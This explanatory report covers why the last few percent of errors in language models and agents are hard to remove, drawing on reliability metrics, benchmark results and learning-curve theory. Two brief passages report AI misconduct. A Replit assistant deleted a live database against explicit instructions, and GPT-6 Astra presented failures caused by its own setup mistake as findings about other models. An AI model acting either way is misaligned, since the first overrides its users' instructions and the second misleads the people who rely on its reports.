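# Last-mile reliability in language models: why the final few percent of errors is the hardest to remove

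## What the last few percent means and how it is counted

Last-mile reliability is the problem of getting a system that usually works to work nearly always. The phrase comes from telecommunications and parcel delivery, where the final stretch to each house is very expensive for its length. In artificial intelligence, it mostly concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are language models that operate other software to carry out tasks such as changing a hotel booking or repairing a program. These systems often become good at a new kind of task quickly but take much longer to become dependable. The residual error is the share of cases a system still gets wrong after it has learned to handle most of them.

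The common claim that the last few percent of errors are the hardest to remove may well be right, but people mean several different things by it, and the impression comes partly from the scale on which they plot progress. Judging the claim therefore requires first deciding how to count errors.

### Nines, and a plateau that may not be there

Engineers who keep websites and networks running count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate: 90% success is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is minus the base-10 logarithm of the failure rate, so 80% success is 0.7 of a nine. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large online services, gives two figures that illustrate the size of the unit. A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day at four nines may fail 250 of them. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% removes nine in ten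 failures, although it adds only 0.09 of a percentage point, which is too small to see on most charts.

Success rates can make steady progress look like stagnation as they approach 100%. If a model fails on 20% of a fixed set of tasks and its successors halve the failure rate every year, the success rate rises from 80% to 90% in the first year, to 95% in the second, and to 97.5% in the third.

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Nines |
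|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 200 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 50 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 25 | 1.6 |

The yearly gain shrinks from ten points to two and a half, even though the error rate falls by the same proportion each year. At this pace, the score gains another nine about every 3.3 years, indefinitely. Someone who had seen only the first two rows could extend the ten-point gain and wrongly predict a perfect score in year 2.

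Real slowdowns also happen, and they look much the same on an accuracy chart. If the yearly failure rate ran 20%, 10%, 7%, 6%, accuracy would run 80%, 90%, 93%, 94%, and the curve would bend roughly like the one above. But the model in the table halves its failures every year, while this one halves them once and removes only a seventh in the last year. On a logarithmic plot of the failure rate, constant halving gives a straight line, and a real slowdown flattens it.

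### Success on one attempt, on any, on all

An accuracy figure for a language model is normally its pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times and report two more measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks the system solves at least once in k attempts. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share it solves on every one of k attempts. Both equal pass@1 when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

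Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test in which agents handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers. They accepted pass@k for programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working attempt, but a customer service agent has to handle the same request properly every time someone makes it. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, criticizes the use of pass@k for agents more bluntly. Much of the disagreement can be resolved by asking whether there is a verifier, meaning a program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. Extra attempts are useful when a good verifier can choose among them, but without one the user receives an arbitrary attempt and cannot tell whether it succeeded. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on what repeated sampling can achieve and pass^k as a lower bound on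 consistent performance.

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, and attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. Since p is unknown in practice, evaluators run the task n times, count c successes, and estimate p^k as the fraction of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 4, that is 3,060 of 4,845 groups, or 63%. Raising the observed 90% to the fourth power gives 66%. This method tends to overestimate because it can count the same successful run more than once.

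### What one average hides

Suppose two agents both score 90% on pass@1. One is erratic and succeeds 90% of the time on every task. The other is patchy and always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten but always fails on the tenth. The patchy agent scores higher on pass^4, which requires all four attempts to succeed, with 90% against the erratic agent's 66% (0.9⁴). The erratic agent scores higher on pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, with 99.99% against 90%.

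Once users know which tasks the patchy agent fails, they can give those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. They can't do this with the erratic agent because it could fail on any task, but a good verifier and a few retries would eliminate almost all of its failures.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reason that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how an agent will behave. One of its measures takes each task's success rate p, computes (2p − 1)², and averages over tasks. The patchy agent scores a perfect 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, the paper found that reliability in its broader sense, which also covers abilities such as coping with rephrased instructions, improved only a little while accuracy rose. This finding is not about residual error, since an agent that always fails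 the same tenth of its tasks is perfectly consistent on the (2p − 1)² measure.

Real models differ in this way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for computer access, and checked whether they had changed the right records and no others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3% and Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, averaged 57.4%, a gap well inside the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra solved 231 tasks on all 20 attempts and 147 on none, while Kimi-K3 solved 68 on all 20 and 31 on none. Kimi-K3 therefore had mixed results on 408 tasks, compared with 129 for GPT-6 Astra. A business that needed the same task done correctly every time would do much better with GPT-6 Astra, but one that could check results and retry would do better with Kimi-K3, which solved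 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra.

Succeeding on all 20 attempts doesn't prove that a model will succeed every time. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task will still pass all 20 attempts about one time in eight. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 17.6% for Kimi-K3, although it passed all 20 attempts on only 68 of 507 tasks, or 13.4%. Their figure is higher because they raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes still adds 0.36 of a success to the total.

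Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why that shortcut overestimates, and also warn against computing pass^k from the overall average instead of from each task separately. The resulting error can be large. On τ-bench, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have solved only 2% of them eight times in a row. If it had always solved the same 61% of tasks and always failed the rest, the figure would have been 61%. Yao and colleagues measured about 25%, so the model was a mixture of the two, which can't be determined from the single-attempt average alone.

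The choice of measure can affect whether a model appears to have improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points, depending on the line of business, but its pass@20 score barely changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do.

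### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described improving reliability as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". Karpathy thought these further gains matter most where failure has serious consequences. He included production software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's personal data, but not "vibe coding", in which a person lets a model write a program without much scrutiny.

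This is a rule of thumb from someone with long experience of one hard problem, and he offered no measurements for it. It is precise enough to test, however, and it is only one of the things people mean when they call the last errors the hardest:

- Rising cost per point: each percentage point of accuracy costs more than the one before.
- Constant cost per nine: each tenfold cut in failures costs the same. This is Karpathy's claim.
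- Rising cost per nine: each tenfold cut costs more than the one before.

The claim that each percentage point takes more work than the last is by far the weakest, and it is almost certain to be true. Starting from zero, the first nine covers 90 percentage points, the second covers 9, and the third covers 0.9. If every nine took the same amount of work, the average point would take ten times as much work with each new nine. Even if each nine took half as much work as the one before, the average point would still take five times as much. So the usual evidence, that the last few points took a lot of work, cannot show that nines are getting harder to reach.

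The other two claims lead to very different dates. The table follows a team that works at a steady pace and has reached 90% after two years.

| Time each new nine takes | Reaches 90% | Reaches 99% | Reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 |
| As long as the last | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
| Twice as long as the last | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 14 |

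Google is pessimistic, at least about online services, writing that an improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more" than the previous one, counting both spare machines and engineering time diverted from other work. The chapter does not define the size of an improvement. If it means adding a nine, the cost per nine could rise steeply. But the claim is about server fleets, where the standard remedy is to buy duplicates of everything, and there is no obvious reason why costs should rise the same way for language models.

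A field whose budgets grow every year may reach each new nine on a regular schedule even if each one costs more than the last. The schedule would slip once the budgets stopped growing. The steady halving in the earlier table is therefore compatible with all three claims.

A forecast of when AI can work unsupervised depends mostly on the difference between those rows. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlighted from the same interview, Karpathy described an agent as something like an employee or intern one would hire, and he expected such agents to take about a decade. An assistant that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to someone who reads everything it produces. Removing that reader requires more nines of reliability, and a forecaster has to estimate how many and how long each will take.

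How many nines a system needs depends on the job. Google points out that a person using a 99% reliable phone cannot tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one, so some nines are wasted. Systems that produce more output need more nines. Patel put the human driver's record at roughly one mistake every seven years and observed that a coding agent, working constantly, would get through the equivalent of seven years' output in far less time. Severity also matters, but pass@1, pass@k and pass^k don't measure it. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database against explicit instructions. Under all three measures, that counts as one failure, the same as a badly formatted answer.

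## How often current models fail at simple and routine tasks

In late 2026, the best language models get 2% to 4% of answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam, a set of questions that most people would find easy. Google DeepMind released the exam in November 2026. The error rate is a poor guide to how often chatbots fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. But the exam repeats and varies each question, so it gives some idea of how the remaining errors are distributed.

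### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short prompts, some with a picture. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

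The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, or 1.4 to 1.7 nines. They scored much lower on family pass^4, which extends pass^k by requiring success on related prompts as well as on repeated runs. The five averaged 85.8%, and the best, which Faisal identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Family pass^4 most naturally means that a model must answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four runs, for sixteen correct answers. The published figures fit this reading better than a more lenient one that requires only one correct answer per prompt. Under the lenient reading, a model that was wrong 4% of the time could fail at most 16% of the families, or 18% allowing for rounding, but the lowest of the five failed 19.5%.

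All five scored 100% on family pass@4, the matching measure of whether a model can succeed at least once, so no model failed any family completely. Kelly and colleagues conclude that these models mostly have the ability but don't use it consistently. That is probably right, but the errors also cluster in certain families. If a model's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, a 98% success rate would produce sixteen correct answers in only 72% of families (0.98¹⁶), and all five models did better than that.

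If the top scorer was also the model with 98% on single attempts, its wrong answers all fell within about 7.6% of the families, and it got roughly one answer in four wrong in those families. The family score would be the same whether it missed one of the four variations every time or missed all four occasionally.

Visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text and symbols. One likely explanation is that further reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake but can't recover a detail the model misread in the image.

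Weaker models were far less reliable, although they could usually find the right answer in at least one of several attempts. Across 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass@4 ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. These models would have scored nearly the same on a test that counted only the best of several attempts.

### Why these are not everyday failure rates

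Kelly and colleagues chose which skills to test based on elementary mistakes that people had shared widely on social media. They wrote new seed questions and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in May and June 2026. Each model tried each question four times. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of the twenty answers was wrong and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

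This filter makes sense for a test, since a question that every model always gets right can't distinguish between models, but it inflates the error rate. If every model on the panel had a 10% chance of missing a question, that question would pass the filter 88% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would pass only 18% of the time. To estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, you would have to add back the questions that the panel answered perfectly, and there could be a great many.

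The filter probably distorts the results less for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not on the panel, than for the models that were. The difference between single-attempt and repeated scores is also safer to rely on than either score alone, because both come from the same questions.

### Agents over two years

Humanity's First Exam uses single questions with no tools, so it leaves out most of what can go wrong when a model acts on someone's behalf. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents, and they divided reliability into four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

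- Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it still works when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in the narrow sense they use, is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

Their measure of outcome consistency is the (2p − 1)² score from the previous section, with p estimated from five runs of each task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four or one, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three or two. Using only five runs slightly overstates the consistency of an erratic agent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a true score of 0.64, but would average 0.71 with five runs, because it would often pass all five by luck.

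The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out another 24 airline tasks that had known errors. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

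Not every part of that score improved. Newer models were much better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But on GAIA they were no better at giving higher confidence to tasks they would get right than to tasks they would get wrong, and some of the most recent models were worse. Most agents coped well with deliberate faults such as tool errors, but many still had trouble when the researchers only reworded the instructions. Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

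Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more from run to run. The formula may also partly explain this. A model that fails a task every time gets a consistency score of 1. As its success rate rises from 0% to 50%, the score falls to 0, and it returns to 1 only as the rate approaches 100%. A flat consistency score over two years could therefore partly reflect models starting to succeed sometimes at tasks they used to fail every time.

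The study has other limitations. It used 26 airline tasks, so each one is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. The researchers used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. Where possible, they also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. They note that this may overstate reliability, since agents sometimes need a higher setting to reach their best accuracy. The newest models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, so the study can't show whether the slow trend continued into late 2026.

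### Whether better models make reliability a separate question

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is redundant with capability only at perfect accuracy, since a model that is right every time is also perfectly consistent. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder tests, so the gap should persist. Two models with the same accuracy can still differ as much as the patchy and erratic agents of the previous section, which is a reason to keep measuring reliability separately.

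The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, at least for consistency. If a model's average success rate is a, its true outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. At 90% the lowest possible value is 0.64, and at 98% it is 0.92. Rising accuracy therefore forces consistency to be high well before accuracy reaches 100%. The point about harder tests also applies more to the research frontier than to any particular job, since an airline's refund requests do not get harder when researchers publish a harder benchmark.

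A high score on one set of instructions doesn't guarantee a high score when the same instructions are reworded. In some tasks, even small inconsistencies matter. On Humanity's First Exam, models with at least 96% accuracy lost credit for between 8% and 20% of the question families when they had to be right repeatedly. Anyone running such a model unsupervised would want to know whether the same few requests cause all the failures.

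### Routine office work

Performance is much worse on ordinary professional work, where tasks can take hours and have no simple answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's tasks and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%.

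In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

October's average is the share of items on a grading checklist that the work satisfied, while pass@1 is the share of tasks that succeeded. At a score of 65%, a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues warn that this score doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may be satisfying the easier items first.

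A similar gap appeared in AA-Briefcase, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that simulates projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the checklist criteria than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

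Some of the mistakes at Epoch would be hard to catch without redoing part of the work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. Other mistakes were obvious at a glance, such as a cluttered chart that Fable 5.1 produced after seeing many examples of Epoch's clean style.

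Epoch's test also has a selection effect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its own work. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing it even as they learn to do more. The result that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the tasks that remained. Epoch also set a fairly low bar for the chart task, success "most of the time", presumably because a person can spot a bad chart in seconds.

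### Which failures are random and which are fixed

A random failure may disappear if the model tries the same task again, while a fixed, or systematic, failure comes back every time.

The evaluation group METR runs each of its software tasks six times, which helps to distinguish tasks a model consistently fails from those it fails only sometimes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the results for GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. These tasks are near GPT-5's time horizon, the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed about half the time. GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

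If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have had mixed results on 97% of them. Whether it completed a two-hour task therefore depended mostly on which task it was given. Li and colleagues' results on business tasks, described in the previous section, allow a comparison with newer models.

| Model and tasks | Runs per task | Always succeeded | Mixed | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
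| GPT-5, software tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours (METR) | 6 | About 33% | About 33% | About 33% |
| GPT-6 Astra, business tasks (Li and colleagues) | 20 | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Kimi-K3, business tasks (Li and colleagues) | 20 | 13% | 80% | 6% |
| Imaginary model with a 50% chance on every task | 6 | 1.6% | 97% | 1.6% |

GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on a smaller share of tasks than GPT-5 did, even though it had more chances to fail, with twenty runs per task instead of six. But the tasks were quite different, so this doesn't show that newer models are more consistent. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with Kimi-K3 is more informative because they attempted the same tasks and had almost the same average. Many failures that were fixed for one model were random for the other. Whether a failure is random or fixed therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a buyer would have to measure it again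 after switching models.

There is less evidence on particular kinds of error. Mistakes in visual perception seem to fall between fixed failures and intermittent ones. They account for most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam. The top models' mistakes there cluster in certain task families, and extra reasoning does little to remove them, which suggests a real weakness. Yet the same models solved every family at least once. The poor judgment in Epoch's tests looks more like a fixed failure, since the models were generally worse at open-ended work than at clearly defined work such as coding. But an average checklist score can't show whether a second attempt would have gone better.

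The distinction between consistent and random failures also depends on what counts as the same task. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a travel agent that books the right flight when the user asks for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM". If the second wording fails every time, an engineer who reruns it will see the same failure and can repair it. A company whose customers use both wordings will see an agent that sometimes books the wrong flight. Some failures that look random in use are probably consistent failures that nobody has traced to their cause.

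A small number of runs can also make a random failure look consistent. A model that fails a task in all six runs could still have a true success rate as high as 39%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. After twenty failures in a row, the limit is still 14%. The model may therefore eventually succeed at some tasks in the "always failed" column, and it is likely to eventually fail some in the "always succeeded" column.

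## Learning curves and the long tail of rare cases

When a model fails the same task on every attempt, one common explanation is that it saw too few similar cases in training. Researchers study how errors fall with experience by drawing learning curves, which plot a model's error against the amount of data or computing power (compute) that went into training it. These curves often follow a power law over a wide range, meaning that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always divides the error by a fixed factor. The usual formula is

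error = floor + a × D^(−b)

where D is the amount of data or compute and a sets the scale. The exponent b determines how fast the error falls, and the floor is the error that remains however large D becomes.

### The price of a nine

If the floor is zero, each additional nine requires multiplying D by 10^(1/b), so the price depends entirely on b.

| Exponent b | Increase in D that halves the errors | Increase in D that adds a nine |
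|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

Suppose a model reaches 90% accuracy after a million examples. If the learning-curve exponent b is 0.5, the model needs 100 million examples to reach 99% and 10 billion to reach 99.9%. If b is 0.1, it needs 10 million billion examples to reach 99%. Small mistakes in estimating b can therefore make a forecast badly wrong. If b is 0.1 but is estimated as 0.12, the forecast underestimates the data needed for each tenfold reduction in errors by a factor of almost 50.

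Progress is slower still when the error has a floor that more data can't lower. If the error is 1% + 9% × D^(−0.5), where D is the amount of data as a multiple of today's, it starts at 10% and falls to 1.9% with 100 times the data and 1.09% with 10,000 times. This slowdown is real, because no amount of data brings accuracy to two nines (99%).

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, credits the best-known measurements of such curves to researchers at Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020. They found power laws for data, model size and compute, provided that a shortage of one did not limit the gains from the others. The exponents OpenAI measured were below 0.5, so cutting error tenfold would take more than 100 times as much data, model size or compute. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, reviews these laws alongside DeepMind's Chinchilla laws of 2022, and says the central question is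 how to divide limited compute between a larger model and more data.

For language models, however, these laws mainly describe prediction loss, not the share of tasks a model gets wrong. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to compute this loss using the text "I really like", where the actual next word is "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "chocolate", so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and 99% gives 0.01. The average over a large body of text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity.

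A model can lower its loss without giving more correct answers. If it raises the probability of the correct word from 30% to 40%, its loss on that word falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but it is still more likely to choose a wrong word that it rates at 50%. Loss also has a floor that many tasks don't have, because some text can't be predicted with certainty, such as what a person will say they like. Without knowing that floor, one can't say how many "nines" of loss a model has gained. An exponent fitted to loss can't simply be applied to the rate of failed refunds or broken programs.

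### How rare cases produce a power law

Many tasks have a long tail of different kinds of cases that are each rare but together make up a large share of the total. Strange events on the road are a familiar example. Hutter showed that a long tail is enough to produce a power-law learning curve, even for a learner that only memorizes.

In Hutter's model, cases arrive at random. The learner answers correctly if it has seen that exact case before and makes an error if it hasn't. If case i has frequency θ_i, the chance that it does not appear in the first n examples and then comes up next is θ_i × (1 − θ_i)^n. Adding this up over all cases gives the expected error.

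Now suppose the frequency of the i-th commonest case is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), where α is a positive number. This is a Zipf distribution, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The power law follows in three steps:

1. After n examples, the learner has probably seen the cases that are more common than one in n, and has probably missed the rarer ones. The boundary lies at about rank n^(1/(1+α)).
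2. The combined frequency of all cases beyond rank r is proportional to r^(−α).
3. Putting the boundary rank in place of r gives an error proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)).

The exponent b is therefore α/(1+α). It is always less than 1, so a nine always costs more than a tenfold increase in data.

In one example with α = 1, the most common case makes up half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and the i-th 1/(i(i+1)). The exponent is 0.5, and Hutter calculates more exactly that the error is about 0.886/√n.

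| Examples seen | Error | Different cases seen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.89% | 176 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.089% | 1,771 |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires covering ten times as many different cases, and the rarest of these are a hundred times rarer than the rarest needed before. Most of the extra data repeats cases already seen. About one in six of the first hundred examples is a new case, compared with only about one in 620 between the ten-thousandth example and the millionth.

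A heavier tail requires far more data. With α = 0.1, the exponent is 1/11 and the learner needs about 600 billion examples to reach 90% accuracy, the first nine. Each additional nine takes 100 billion times as much data as the one before.

### Tails that end

When the tail is finite, removing the last errors can take few extra examples. If a job consists of exactly 1,000 equally common cases, the learner's error after n examples is about e^(−n/1000). It reaches 90% accuracy after 2,300 examples, 99% after 4,600 and 99.9% after 6,900, so every nine takes another 2,300 examples. This is the only case so far that literally fits Karpathy's statement that every nine takes the same amount of work.

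Hutter also points out that some groups of cases can be much more common than others, which gives a learning curve with several phases. Even a real slowdown on a logarithmic plot can therefore be temporary. Suppose 90% of the requests to a help desk fall into 100 equally common types, and the other 10% fall into 10,000 equally common types. A memorizing learner would have an error rate of 11% after 500 requests and still 9% after 10,000. Progress would have nearly stopped by then, and someone looking at the curve might reasonably conclude that it had stopped completely. But the error rate would fall to 1% after about 230,000 requests, and to 0.1% after another 230,000.

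Hutter took the first 20,469 words of a book from the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection for testing data compression, and computed the learning curve for sorting them into categories. More than half of the different words appeared only once. The error followed a power law fairly well at first, then fell faster, because a finite text eventually runs out of new words.

It therefore matters a great deal whether a model's task has a limited number of rare cases. An airline offers a limited number of fares and refund rules, but its customers can combine them in a very large number of ways and describe each combination in their own words. A model that understood the rules would not have to learn each of these cases separately, as a memorizing learner would.

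### What the memorizing learner leaves out

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but argues that it captures a true reason for power laws in data. The model's main omission is generalization, which merges many cases into one and shortens the tail. For example, a person who has learned to refund a Tuesday flight can refund a Wednesday flight without being shown how.

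If this merging follows fixed categories, Hutter's result still nearly holds, with categories in place of cases. But he thinks it more plausible that the categories change as the learner sees more data, which would change the exponent. He doesn't know whether the formula α/(1+α) holds outside his model.

Later theory covers learners that infer rules. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's model with one in which hidden rules build each example in several levels, roughly as grammar builds phrases from words and sentences from phrases. A learner that has to infer these rules has an S-shaped learning curve, with little progress at first and then quick improvement once it has enough examples. The number needed is proportional to m^L, where m is the number of ways to write each part and L is the number of levels.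 With eight ways to write each part, every added level multiplies the data needed by eight. Experiments with deep image-recognition networks confirmed this. Learning rules can therefore produce the fast early gains that language models often show on a new kind of task, while memorization alone does not.

Hutter argues indirectly that real tails are very long. A model with a fixed number of parameters normally gives exponents of 0.5 or 1, depending on how one measures error. OpenAI's exponents were lower, which suggests to him that real data is unlimited in complexity. The argument is reasonable, but small exponents could have a cause other than rare cases. An older theory that Hutter reviews derives them from geometry alone. When a model approximates an irregular function of d variables on a grid, the error falls only as the number of parameters to the power −1/d. With ten variables, b is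 0.1, and cutting the error tenfold takes ten billion times more parameters, even if no case is rarer than any other. That theory concerns model size, so the two explanations could both be true. But a developer would respond to them differently, since collecting rare cases helps only with the tail.

The long tail also poorly explains the errors of models that succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. Hutter's learner either knows a case or doesn't, so after training it would always succeed or always fail at a given task. GPT-6 Astra comes fairly close to this on Li and colleagues' business tasks. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on most of the same tasks, and had presumably learned something relevant to them. More examples might still help such a model, but the number of cases it has never seen would not predict its error rate.

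### Whether every nine takes equal work

On a power law, each nine multiplies the required data or compute by the same factor, so each nine takes far more additional data or compute than the one before. This is the rising case in the classification from the start of this report. Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work would be wrong if "work" meant examples or computer time.

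It could still describe what a development team experiences, since a team with a steadily growing budget can add nines at regular intervals. The length of the interval depends on the growth rate and on b.

| Yearly growth in resources | Years per nine, b = 0.5 | Years per nine, b = 0.25 | Years per nine, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 | 13.3 | 33.2 |
| Fourfold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 16.6 |
| Tenfold | 2 | 4 | 10 |

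With fourfold annual growth and an exponent of 0.5, the failure rate halves every year, as in the first table of this report. An engineer who worked through those years might well conclude that each additional nine of reliability took the same effort, even though each cost a hundred times as much as the one before.

Suppose the team has been quadrupling its data every year, but from now on adds only as much each year as it added last year. The next nine would take 132 years instead of 3.3. Anyone who forecasts that nines will keep coming at a steady rate is therefore also forecasting that resources will keep growing, or that better methods will replace that growth.

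Better methods can improve on the curve because the formula treats a and b as fixed, while researchers spend much of their time trying to change them. A method that makes compute four times as effective has the same effect on the curve as using four times the compute. A method that raised b would help more, since it would reduce the compute needed for every later nine of reliability.

### Choosing the data

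The simplest way to reduce error faster than the learning curve is to avoid repeated examples of the same case. If a developer could obtain exactly one example of each case, starting with the most common, the error after m examples would be 1/(m+1) in the worked example with α = 1.

| Target accuracy | Random examples needed | Perfectly chosen examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79 | 9 |
| 99% | 7,900 | 99 |
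| 99.9% | 790,000 | 999 |

Each additional nine now requires ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. For any α, perfect selection raises the exponent from α/(1+α) to α, which makes the data multiplier for each nine ten times smaller. This saves a great deal of data, but the error still follows a power law. With the heavy tail of α = 0.1, each nine would still need ten billion times as much data. Perfect selection would also require the developer to know which cases the model was missing, and nobody has a complete list of rare cases.

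Evidence from actual language models suggests that better data has helped a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it to follow instructions or solve problems. They chose a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using combinations of design and text. Comparing losses between models trained on different text would have been unfair, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

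By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs had cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they had about the same effect as 44 times more compute. If error on some task followed a power law with b at 0.5, they would add about 0.8 of a nine over six years without any increase in compute. With b at 0.1, they would add 0.16.

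These conversions are only illustrative, because easy multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to the last errors on a hard job. The 2019 collection contained about nine billion tokens from web pages that users of the site Reddit had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the collections were far larger, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model. This selection may also help large models less than small ones, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. Patel and Han suggest that a large model may do better with as much text as possible, even if most of it is poor. If developers filter heavily, the model has to train on the remaining text dozens of times, which gives worse results than a larger collection of lower average quality.

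Filtering could even make a model worse on rare cases. A filter that raises the average score keeps the text that helps with common questions. But the only page describing an unusual software fault might be badly written, and the filter might remove it as junk. Patel and Han didn't test this, and an overall average would hardly show the effect.

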